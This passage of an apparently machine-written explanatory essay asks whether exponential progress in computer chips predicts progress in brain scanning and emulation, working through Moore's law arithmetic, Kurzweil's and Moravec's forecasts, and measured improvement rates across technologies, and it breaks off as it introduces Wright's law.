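# Does exponential progress in computer chips predict progress in neuroscience and brain emulation?

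## What Moore's law measures and what brain emulation requires

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, which has been about two years for most of the law's history. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a modern processor holds billions of them. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. No emulation of a mammal's brain exists yet. Some forecasters have used the record of chips to predict the future of brain emulation. They expect brain scanning and neuroscience to improve about as fast as chips have, or emulation to arrive once computers are powerful enough to run it.

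### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, but with too many, defects spoil so many chips that the savings disappear. Moore put the cheapest number at about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he projected that it would keep doing so for another decade, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

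Moore had very little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real points on Moore's graph (8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965) plus a single component for 1959. Ten more doublings from 64 give 65,536, which was Moore's forecast.

The prediction came true, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined what had caused the growth. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he attributed a factor of 20 since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, which together explain a 640-fold increase. The actual increase was about 65,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Moore thought such improvements could add at most another factor of four. Because this largest contributor was nearly exhausted, he expected the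 pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was estimating how fast chips would gain speed, not components. The Computer History Museum's *1965* says that the name "Moore's law" came from the engineer Carver Mead. It also describes the forecast as self-fulfilling, because chip makers adopted it as a timetable and worked to meet it.

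### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. Sources on chips and on brains state the pace both as a doubling time and as a yearly growth rate. If a quantity grows as e^(rt), where t is time in years and r is the continuous growth rate, its doubling time is ln(2)/r and its yearly growth rate is e^r − 1. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) use these formulas in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* to turn a fitted line into a rate.

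A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows at a continuous rate of 0.693/1.5, or 46 percent a year. Because growth compounds within the year, after twelve months the quantity is 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59 times its starting value, a gain of 59 percent. One author's 46 percent and another's 59 percent can therefore describe the same growth.

The other formula needed is the time to close a gap:

T = d × log2(G)

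Here d is the doubling time and G is the factor still missing. The base-2 logarithm of G is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A thousandfold gap takes almost exactly ten doublings, so a technology that doubles every two years closes it in 20 years. The same formula works for a falling cost if d is the halving time.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth (compounded) | Growth over 30 years | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
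|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 59% | about 1,000,000-fold | 15 years |
| 2 years | 41% | about 33,000-fold | 20 years |
| 7 years | 10% | about 20-fold | 70 years |
| 23.4 years | 3% | about 2.4-fold | 233 years |

All four rows show exponential growth. Knowing that a field "improves exponentially" is therefore almost useless for forecasting without the doubling time. Over 30 years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every seven years grows about 20-fold.

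The formula also assumes that d is constant and that G is known, and these assumptions often fail. Moore had to double his own estimate of d after ten years, and choosing a value for G requires knowing how much improvement is enough.

### Density, speed and price-performance

People use "Moore's law" for at least three quantities, and these have not moved together.

Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. The number on a chip can rise faster than density, because chips can also get larger. By Moore's 1975 figures, the number of components on a chip had risen 65,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling every year, while density had risen about 3,200-fold, doubling every 1.4 years.

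Computing speed is the number of calculations a machine completes per second. For decades it rose with the number of transistors on a chip, because smaller transistors also switched faster. The Soft Machines blog essay *Moore's Law, past and future* puts the growth in computing power at 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. After that, chips could no longer run faster without overheating, so designers turned to putting several processors on one chip and to specialised designs. The most important of these is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once and now does most AI work.

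Price-performance is how much useful output one dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as arithmetic operations per second per dollar of a chip's price, adjusted for inflation. This is the figure that matters for predicting when a large computation will become affordable, and it can grow much more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked the fastest data-centre GPU sold each year from 2007 to 2025 by Nvidia, the dominant maker. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 69 percent a year, doubling every 1.3 years. Launch prices also rose 23 percent a year, so speed per dollar rose only about 37 percent a year (1.69 ÷ 1.23), doubling every 2.2 years. At these rates, over 18 years speed grows roughly 12,000-fold and speed per dollar about 300-fold, so a forecast that used the growth in speed to estimate costs would be wrong by a factor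 of about 40.

### The chip trend in 2025 and 2026

Growth in transistor density has slowed the most. Soft Machines estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy in each generation of chips, which is a more reliable measure than trade names like "2 nm" that no longer describe a real dimension. Density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. A redesign of the transistor kept the trend going through most of the 2010s, but the trend has flattened markedly since 2020. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, finds the same slowdown in the number of transistors per processor, using data from 1975 to 2025.

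The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, suggest that this will continue. TSMC (2025) scheduled its N2 process for volume production late that year and its successor, A14, for 2028. A14's logic density is 23 percent higher than N2's, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Over three years, that is about 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. The next step, which TSMC (2026) plans for 2029, reduces area by another 6 percent.

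That is one company's roadmap, and it covers only logic circuits. TSMC is also joining more pieces of silicon into a single package, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory planned for 2028, so the number of transistors in a product can keep rising after density stalls. But the buyer has to pay for the extra silicon, which wasn't necessary when twice as many transistors fit in the same area.

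Price-performance has held up far better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. It was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives some support to the overall rate. Nvidia's GB300, which appears in the sales data from 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's 2016 P100, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years. An older Epoch AI analysis found slower growth, with a doubling every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every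 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. All these figures use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach.

Computing was still getting cheaper in 2025, at least on AI chips, so Moore's law still held in a loose sense. Much of the gain now comes from designs specialised for AI arithmetic and from less precise number formats, and programs that cannot use these benefit less.

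An emulation would need a great deal of memory as well as arithmetic, and memory has improved more slowly. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the amount of memory and the rate at which data can move between memory and chip have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that on the fastest models, memory per dollar has improved by less than 6 percent a year, a doubling time of about twelve years.

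Since then, supply has run short. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote that the chip industry could not build factories fast enough to meet demand for memory and advanced logic, while technical improvement had "slowed to a crawl". The shortage may pass, but while it lasts, the price of computing depends on demand from other buyers as well as on transistor size.

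### What counts as emulating a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It uses "simulation" for anything that produces the same outputs as a system when given the same inputs, and "emulation" for something that does so because it implements the same internal causes.

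Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This matters for forecasts because a chatbot that imitates a person convincingly is not progress toward emulating that person's brain.

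The definition deliberately leaves the "chosen level" of detail open. A model might treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, divide it into compartments, or track individual molecules. Nobody knows yet whether glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the many signalling chemicals that change how neurons respond are necessary. G in the formula above therefore has no agreed value for the whole project, only for particular parts of it. Zanichelli and colleagues do specify that a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons.

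They name three capabilities that emulation requires. The first is recording activity in a living brain, with electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent markers of neural activity. Researchers need these recordings to learn how neurons behave, which they can't determine from wiring alone, and to have something to test the finished model against.

The next step is to map the wiring. After the animal dies, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that link them. The process destroys the brain, so any recordings from that animal have to be made first.

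Last, modellers combine the wiring and the recordings into equations and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the real activity. They then run the model, ideally connected to a simulated body so that they can compare its behaviour with the animal's. Computers help with every step, but only the modelling is done entirely on computers. Recording and mapping also depend on lenses, electrodes, dyes, diamond knives and living or preserved tissue, which Moore's law doesn't describe.

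How far there is to go depends on the animal. Five species dominate the field, and their approximate neuron counts are these:

| Animal | Neurons | Doublings from the worm |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm 1 mm long | 300 (often given as 302) | 0 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 8 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 9 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 18 |
| Human | 86 billion | 28 |

All the counts are for the brain except the worm's, which is for its whole body. The human count is about 1,200 times the mouse count, a gap of a little over ten doublings. A method that could already cover a whole mouse brain would reach a human one in about 20 years if its capacity doubled every two years, and in about 72 if it doubled every seven. The size of the gap depends on the unit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte (a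 billion gigabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. The gap for mapping is therefore at least eleven doublings.

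## The argument that brain science will keep pace with computing

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the most detailed case that progress in chips predicts progress in brain science. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that Moore's law is one example of a general pattern in technology, and that brain scanning follows the same pattern.

### Better tools and successive methods

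Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns relies on two kinds of feedback. First, engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, so progress speeds up as the tools improve. Chip designers, for example, use computers to design faster chips. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, and the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. He describes each method's progress as an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method nears its limits. Engineers then switch to a new method, which starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to continued exponential growth. His evidence is a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. The machines span five technologies: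 electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000.

This part of the argument has held up fairly well. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep getting cheaper by other means. Computing has kept getting cheaper, although through specialised chips rather than the three-dimensional circuits he expected. But all four changes of method on his graph happened in one industry, which had a huge market and several candidate technologies available. They don't show that a field with less money or fewer alternatives will find a new method each time it needs one.

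### Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil also expressed the feedback as a simple model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He makes two assumptions, written here with the second as a rate:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

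dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W

Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to the amount that already exists, so W and V both grow exponentially, with a doubling time of ln(2)/(c1 × c2).

To explain why the doubling time had been shrinking, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially on its own. The speed of learning becomes c2 × N × V, so the growth rate of W also rises exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth and fits such a curve to the twentieth-century machines.

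Later data do not show the acceleration. The fitted curve implies that computing power per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time of less than a year by 2023. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the actual growth since 2005 at about 11,200-fold and the doubling time at about sixteen months. That is fast exponential growth, but about a twentieth of the growth the curve implies and slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001.

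Even ordinary exponential growth depends on the assumption that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Suppose instead that doubling computing power speeds up learning by only 41 percent, so that the rate of learning is proportional to the square root of computing power. Knowledge then grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If growth starts at one doubling every two years, the gain after 30 years is 33,000-fold under Kurzweil's assumption and 38-fold under the square-root assumption.

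Kurzweil considers the link from knowledge to computing power conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, putting a circuit that is twice as good into a processor design that is three times as good gives a sixfold gain. This is a reasonable defence of the first equation, but it doesn't support the second, which concerns how fast people learn. Nobody measures W separately, so the price record of computers cannot show whether knowledge grew in proportion to V.

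### From computers to brains

W includes only knowledge about building computers, so the model does not cover brains. Kurzweil extends the law to them with several further arguments.

Kurzweil began with scanning. In 2001 technicians could already slice a frozen brain and image the slices, but far too slowly to cover the whole brain. Kurzweil wrote that the law of accelerating returns would provide the necessary speed, "just as it did for the human genome scan". Critics of the Human Genome Project had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the speeds then available, but it finished on schedule. He added that the resolution of scanners for living brains improves with each new generation.

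Kurzweil expected the most detailed scans to come from inside the brain. By 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells ("nanobots") would travel through its capillaries, examine each neuron up close and transmit their data by radio. He reasoned that scanners could already capture very fine detail when close enough to their target, and that the remaining obstacles, size and cost, were both falling exponentially in electronics.

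He also expected models to follow soon after the scans. His example was a program by Lloyd Watts that imitated a large part of the human hearing system and could locate and identify sounds in real time. He wrote that the basic technologies for copying a whole brain already existed and that only their speed, cost and size still had to improve.

Kurzweil's later statements explain why he expected one law to apply so widely. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) counted "our understanding of biology" as information technology, and he told Fortune that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". In the 2006 talk he also offered to forecast the resolution of brain scanning in 2014, and said his figure would probably be correct. He compared technology to a gas, whose pressure is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. In the same way, thousands of unpredictable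 projects can add up to a smooth trend.

The comparison answers the objection that invention is too unpredictable to forecast, but a forecaster still has to measure how fast brain scanning improves and how far it has to go. In 2001 Kurzweil described a plan to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution of just under 200 nanometres, which he called "very close" to what reverse engineering required. The 2025 estimates for mapping brain wiring are based on a resolution of 10 nanometres. That is 20 times finer in each direction, so it requires about 8,000 times as many data points for the same piece of tissue, or thirteen doublings.

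The model can be adapted to brains by letting K stand for knowledge of the brain:

dK/dt = c × V^a

The exponent a measures how strongly brain research responds to computing power. If a is 1, each doubling of computing power doubles the speed of discovery, and K eventually doubles as often as V does. If a is 0.1, each doubling of computing power speeds up discovery by only 7 percent. With V doubling every two years, K would then eventually double every twenty years. Applying Kurzweil's unmodified model to brains assumes that a is 1, which his critics dispute.

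### Three separate claims

Arguments of this kind combine three claims that need different evidence. The common-rate claim is that brain science improves exponentially at a pace like that of chips:

- Information technologies improve exponentially, because each generation of tools helps build the next.
- Brain scanning and neuroscience are information technologies.
- Information technologies improve at similar rates.
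- Therefore brain science will improve at a pace like that of chips.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Accelerating Intelligence*, came close to stating this when he listed "brain scanning speeds and resolutions" among trends comparable to that of computing. Kurzweil (2003), in *Planning A Head*, a letter to Scientific American, gave the same reason as for chips, which is that each stage creates more powerful tools for the next. Measured doubling times for recording or mapping neurons would count against the claim if they were much longer than two years. So would widely differing rates among information technologies, which Kurzweil's own figures from 2001 already show. In those figures, the power of wireless communication doubles every 10 to 11 months, while the width of the smallest parts in various technologies shrinks 5.6-fold per decade, or halves about every four years.

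The tool claim is that cheaper computing speeds up other fields because they use computers as tools:

- Brain researchers use computers to process images, trace neurons and run models.
- Computing is getting cheaper exponentially.
- The cost or speed of computing limits how fast this research can go.
- Therefore cheaper computing speeds up brain research.

Kurzweil relied on this reasoning in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), where he called massive computation "the main element in higher-resolution imaging". The weak form of the tool claim, that computers help, is hard to doubt, since nobody could trace millions of neurons without them. The dispute is about how much they help. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold while the cost of a finished brain map hardly changed, most of that cost would lie in microscopes, tissue or human labour, which would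 count against the strong form. Slow progress in the past would not refute the tool claim, because computers might only now be taking over the slow steps.

The computing-is-enough claim is that brain emulation will arrive at about the time computers can run it:

- Running an emulation takes a certain amount of computing power.
- The trend in price-performance shows when that amount will become affordable.
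- The scans, recordings and models will be ready by then, or soon after.
- Therefore emulation will arrive at about that date.

The worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, provides the clearest test. Simple models of its nervous system take very little computing power. If computers have long been able to run such models and researchers still can't build a faithful one, something other than computing power is holding them back.

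In both the 2001 essay and the 2008 article, Kurzweil says that sufficient hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence in machines, and that the software matters as well. But he expects software to keep up. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how soon anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered 2029, because "both hardware and software are progressing exponentially". His dates therefore depend on the common-rate claim as well as on hardware.

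### Moravec's hardware argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to treating computing power as enough, writing in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He set out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function well. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before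 2030.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about one thirtieth of the estimated power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent measurement of the fraction.

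His evidence that hardware determines the speed of AI progress was better. Computers became far more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines. The typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, and progress was slow. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

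The later history of AI also supports him. Kurzweil recounts in his 2024 book that Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected neurons), suggested in 1964 that stacking them in many layers would overcome their weaknesses. Such networks became widely successful only in the mid-2010s, when computing was cheap enough to train them. Hardware-based forecasts also did better than most expert opinion. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected it around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029.

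Moravec's success is much less relevant to brain emulation, because his estimate was for a different kind of program. The estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such a program is not an emulation, because it reproduces the brain's outputs but not the internal processes that cause them. Developers of modern AI also did not copy their networks from a scanned brain, but trained them on text, images and other data. Kurzweil had expected brain scans to be the most promising source of the software for intelligence. Since AI advanced without them, its progress is not evidence that scanning or brain modelling has kept pace with computing.

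Moravec also did not expect intelligent machines as soon as the hardware was ready. In the 1998 article he estimated that computers would need about another half-century to match people at the hardest skills, such as social interaction. That is some twenty years after the date he predicted for the hardware. The summary in *Rise of the Robots* likewise says that robots with computers of this power will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His writings therefore support the modified claim that hardware determines when serious development can begin, and success follows decades later.

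### How the dated forecasts stand

Kurzweil's forecasts about chips and about brains have had different results so far.

| Kurzweil's forecast (2001) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | Density growth flattened from about 2020 |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023 | About 5 × 10^14 by his own later figures |
| Complete, detailed maps of the human brain by about 2030 | No such map exists |
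| Nanobots scan the brain from inside by 2030 | No such device exists, and he now says the 2030s |

The $1,000 forecast came from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says that a dollar now buys half a trillion calculations per second. At that price, $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14, one-fortieth of the target. With one doubling every sixteen months, the target set for 2023 would be met about seven years late, around 2030. Even that date may be too early. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the 2024 book, the last two points on Kurzweil's price chart are Google chips that customers can rent but not buy, so their prices had to be estimated.

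The same review reports that Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 calculations per second. By that standard, the forecast came true, since $1,000 already buys five times that much computing power. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls raising his own estimate from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The agreement at 10^14 does not establish how much computing power an emulation would need, because Moravec's figure leaves out the workings of individual neurons.

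Kurzweil argued in 2001 that such uncertainty hardly matters, because even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by only a few years. This is roughly right for computing. His own 200-fold revision shifts the date by about ten years if computing power doubles every sixteen months. For a technology that doubles every seven years, the same error would shift the date by more than fifty years. His argument therefore holds for scanning only if scanning improves about as fast as chips.

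In 2002 Kurzweil expected billions of nanobots to be communicating with neurons inside the brain by 2029. That date is still a few years away, but he has already moved the forecast to the 2030s. Business Standard's *Robots in your veins*, a review of the 2024 book, describes nanobots reaching the brain through the capillaries during that decade. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he puts direct links between brains and AI in the 2030s because "we are not quite there yet".

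Even this seems optimistic given the state of the technology. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to put charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use magnetic coils in a cap to read or stimulate neurons. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company was still doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice, and that any product was years away. The particles are also much simpler than nanobots, which would have to travel through the brain, map its connections and transmit the results. Reading out a person's memories is further off still. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in its critical account of Kurzweil, points out that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain.

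Kurzweil's view of the overall pace has not changed. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that he still expected the "Singularity" in 2045, his term for the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, he still predicted that the extension of human thinking by machines "will expand exponentially".

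## How fast different technologies have improved

The common-rate claim is that information technologies improve at similar rates. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Santa Fe Institute have collected decades of data on the cost and performance of many technologies, which can be used to test this claim. The data also cover medical scanners, which are closely related to the brain scanners in Kurzweil's forecasts.

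### Rates in 28 technologies

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) followed 28 technological domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles, so sending data through optical fibres is one domain and sending it through electrical wires is another.

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) explains how the group measured progress in each domain. They chose a performance measure that reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential curve to its past values. The curve's continuous growth rate, k, is the improvement rate.

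Triulzi and Magee (2020) add in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* that the fits use only record-breaking values and, where the series is long enough, only those after 1976. The group used 71 measures. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) list the resulting rates in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, and they range from 3 to 65 percent a year. The table gives eleven of these rates with the implied doubling times.

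| Domain | Performance measure | Years of data | Rate k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | Data rate × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 | 48% | 1.5 years |
| Computed tomography (CT) | Resolution per second | 1971–2006 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 1.9 years |
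| Camera sensitivity | Signal per unit of area | 1987–2008 | 16% | 4.4 years |
| Electrical data transmission | Data rate per dollar | 1858–1983 | 14% | 4.8 years |
| Aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 12% | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 6% | 12 years |
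| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% | 22 years |

These are continuous rates, so 65 percent means growth of 92 percent over a full year. Six of the 28 domains improved faster than processor chips. The median rate was about 15 percent a year, a doubling every four and a half years. No domain improved at a rate between 16 and 24 percent. Almost all of the thirteen domains above that gap handle information, make images or grew out of chip-making. The fifteen below it are mostly machines and ways of producing or storing energy.

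Information technologies tend to improve quickly, as Kurzweil says, but at different rates. Optical fibres and electrical wires do the same job, yet fibres doubled their performance more than four times as fast. That may be because most of the data on wires come from an earlier period, when progress was slower. But camera sensors improved at only a quarter of the pace of optical fibres during roughly the same years, so a difference in period doesn't explain that gap.

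Medical imaging is the best evidence for Kurzweil in these data. MRI and CT scanners, which can image living brains, improved at least as fast as processor chips. But the MRI figure is based on six data points, and its performance measure combines resolution, speed and cost. A scanner that takes the same picture twice as fast at half the price scores four times as high, even though it shows no finer detail. Brain emulation needs images of single neurons and synapses, and the score could rise without scanners getting any closer to producing them.

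A technology that improved as fast as optical data transmission would close the 1,200-fold gap in neurons between a mouse brain and a human one in 11 years. At the median rate it would take 46 years, and at the rate of electric motors it would take about 230 years.

### Moore's curse

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, argued in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that rapid progress in chips had given people false expectations about other technologies. He complained of assurances that fast progress would soon bring hypersonic airplanes, individually tailored cancer cures and printed hearts. He then calculated how quickly some of the technologies that modern life depends on had improved.

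American corn yields rose by 2 percent a year after 1950. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, and the light that indoor lamps give per watt rose by 2.6 percent a year from 1881 to 2014. The fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, or 2.5 percent a year. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010. The speed of intercontinental travel grew fastest of these examples, at 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958. That growth then stopped, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

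Smil concluded that innovation outside microchips proceeds at rates "lower by an order of magnitude". This is right for his examples but too strong as a general rule. Fuel cells have improved by 14 percent a year and aircraft by 12 percent, rates between his figures and those for chips. Several of his measures also have physical limits. A turbine cannot turn more than 100 percent of its heat into electricity, so its efficiency could not have kept doubling every two years.

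Smil's results also depend on what he measured. He tracked the speed of aircraft, while Magee's group multiplied speed by the number of passengers and got a rate of improvement twice as high. The difference is even larger in lighting, where the light from a single LED lamp grew by 36 percent a year from 1972 to 2009.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already answered a similar complaint from Bill Gates, who called exponential improvement rare and said that computing had "spoiled" people. They replied that information technologies improve unusually fast, but that other technologies, such as beer production and offshore gas pipelines, also follow exponential trends. Magee and colleagues likewise found a good exponential fit in all 28 of their domains. Market saturation doesn't seem to end such trends. Woo and Magee (2017),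 in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers, and found that the underlying technologies kept improving at the same pace after sales growth slowed.

This reply doesn't rescue the common-rate claim, which needs similar rates and not only similar curves.

The evidence that all technologies improve exponentially is also weaker than the good fits suggest. Barry and colleagues estimate that hybrid corn yields improve by 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year. At 1.2 percent, yields rise by only about a quarter in twenty years, and over such a short period a straight line fits as well as an exponential curve.

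Fitting only record-breaking values also hides stagnation. A technology that stops setting records adds no new points, so a plateau at the end of its history does not lower its estimated rate of improvement. Plateaus are common in the eleven series of performance data in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. AI Impacts identified the periods and plateaus by eye in series it had chosen as examples, so the counts don't show how often a typical technology stalls.

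### Estimates from patents

The technologies with direct measurements account for less than 15 percent of American patents. To estimate rates for the rest, Magee's group looked for a feature of patents that predicts how fast a technology improves.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that the best predictor of a domain's improvement rate was the centrality of the patents it builds on. A patent is central if many chains of citations, running from older inventions to newer ones, pass through it. The researchers had measured rates for 30 domains, the original 28 plus hybrid corn and magnetic materials. They fitted the relationship between centrality and improvement on a random half of these, tested it on the other half, and repeated this many times with different halves. Centrality accounted for 64 percent of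 the variance in improvement rates.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to nearly the whole American patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains and estimated an improvement rate for each. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, had a higher rate than chips, and the twenty fastest all involved software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports rates from a later version of the work. They range from 2 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for a type of system for exchanging information. More than 80 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. Domains with more patents did not improve much faster.

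The method is better at ranking technologies by how fast they improve than at predicting when they will reach a given level of performance. In Triulzi and Magee's comparison of estimated and measured rates, 9 of the 30 estimates are off by more than a factor of two, so the doubling times are off by the same factor. For genome sequencing, the estimate is 12 percent a year and the measured rate is 29 percent.

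The largest estimated rates deserve the most suspicion. Electronic computation has the most central patents of the 30 domains, and the method estimates that it improves by 102 percent a year, three times the measured 33 percent. The estimates for the fastest software domains are even higher, and there are hardly any measurements to check them against. Singh told MIT News that performance measurements over long periods "have rarely, if ever, been made" for software or clinical medicine. Software may well improve faster than anything else, but a figure of 216 percent is an extrapolation far beyond the highest rate the group had measured.

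The finding that most technologies improve slowly is easier to believe because direct measurements show the same pattern. If we knew only that brain mapping is a technology, we should therefore expect it to improve more slowly than chips.

### Wright's law

All the rates so far treat time as the cause of progress, or at least as a good stand-in for it. An older rule uses production instead. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making airplanes falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever built doubles. In symbols,

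y = B × x^(−w)

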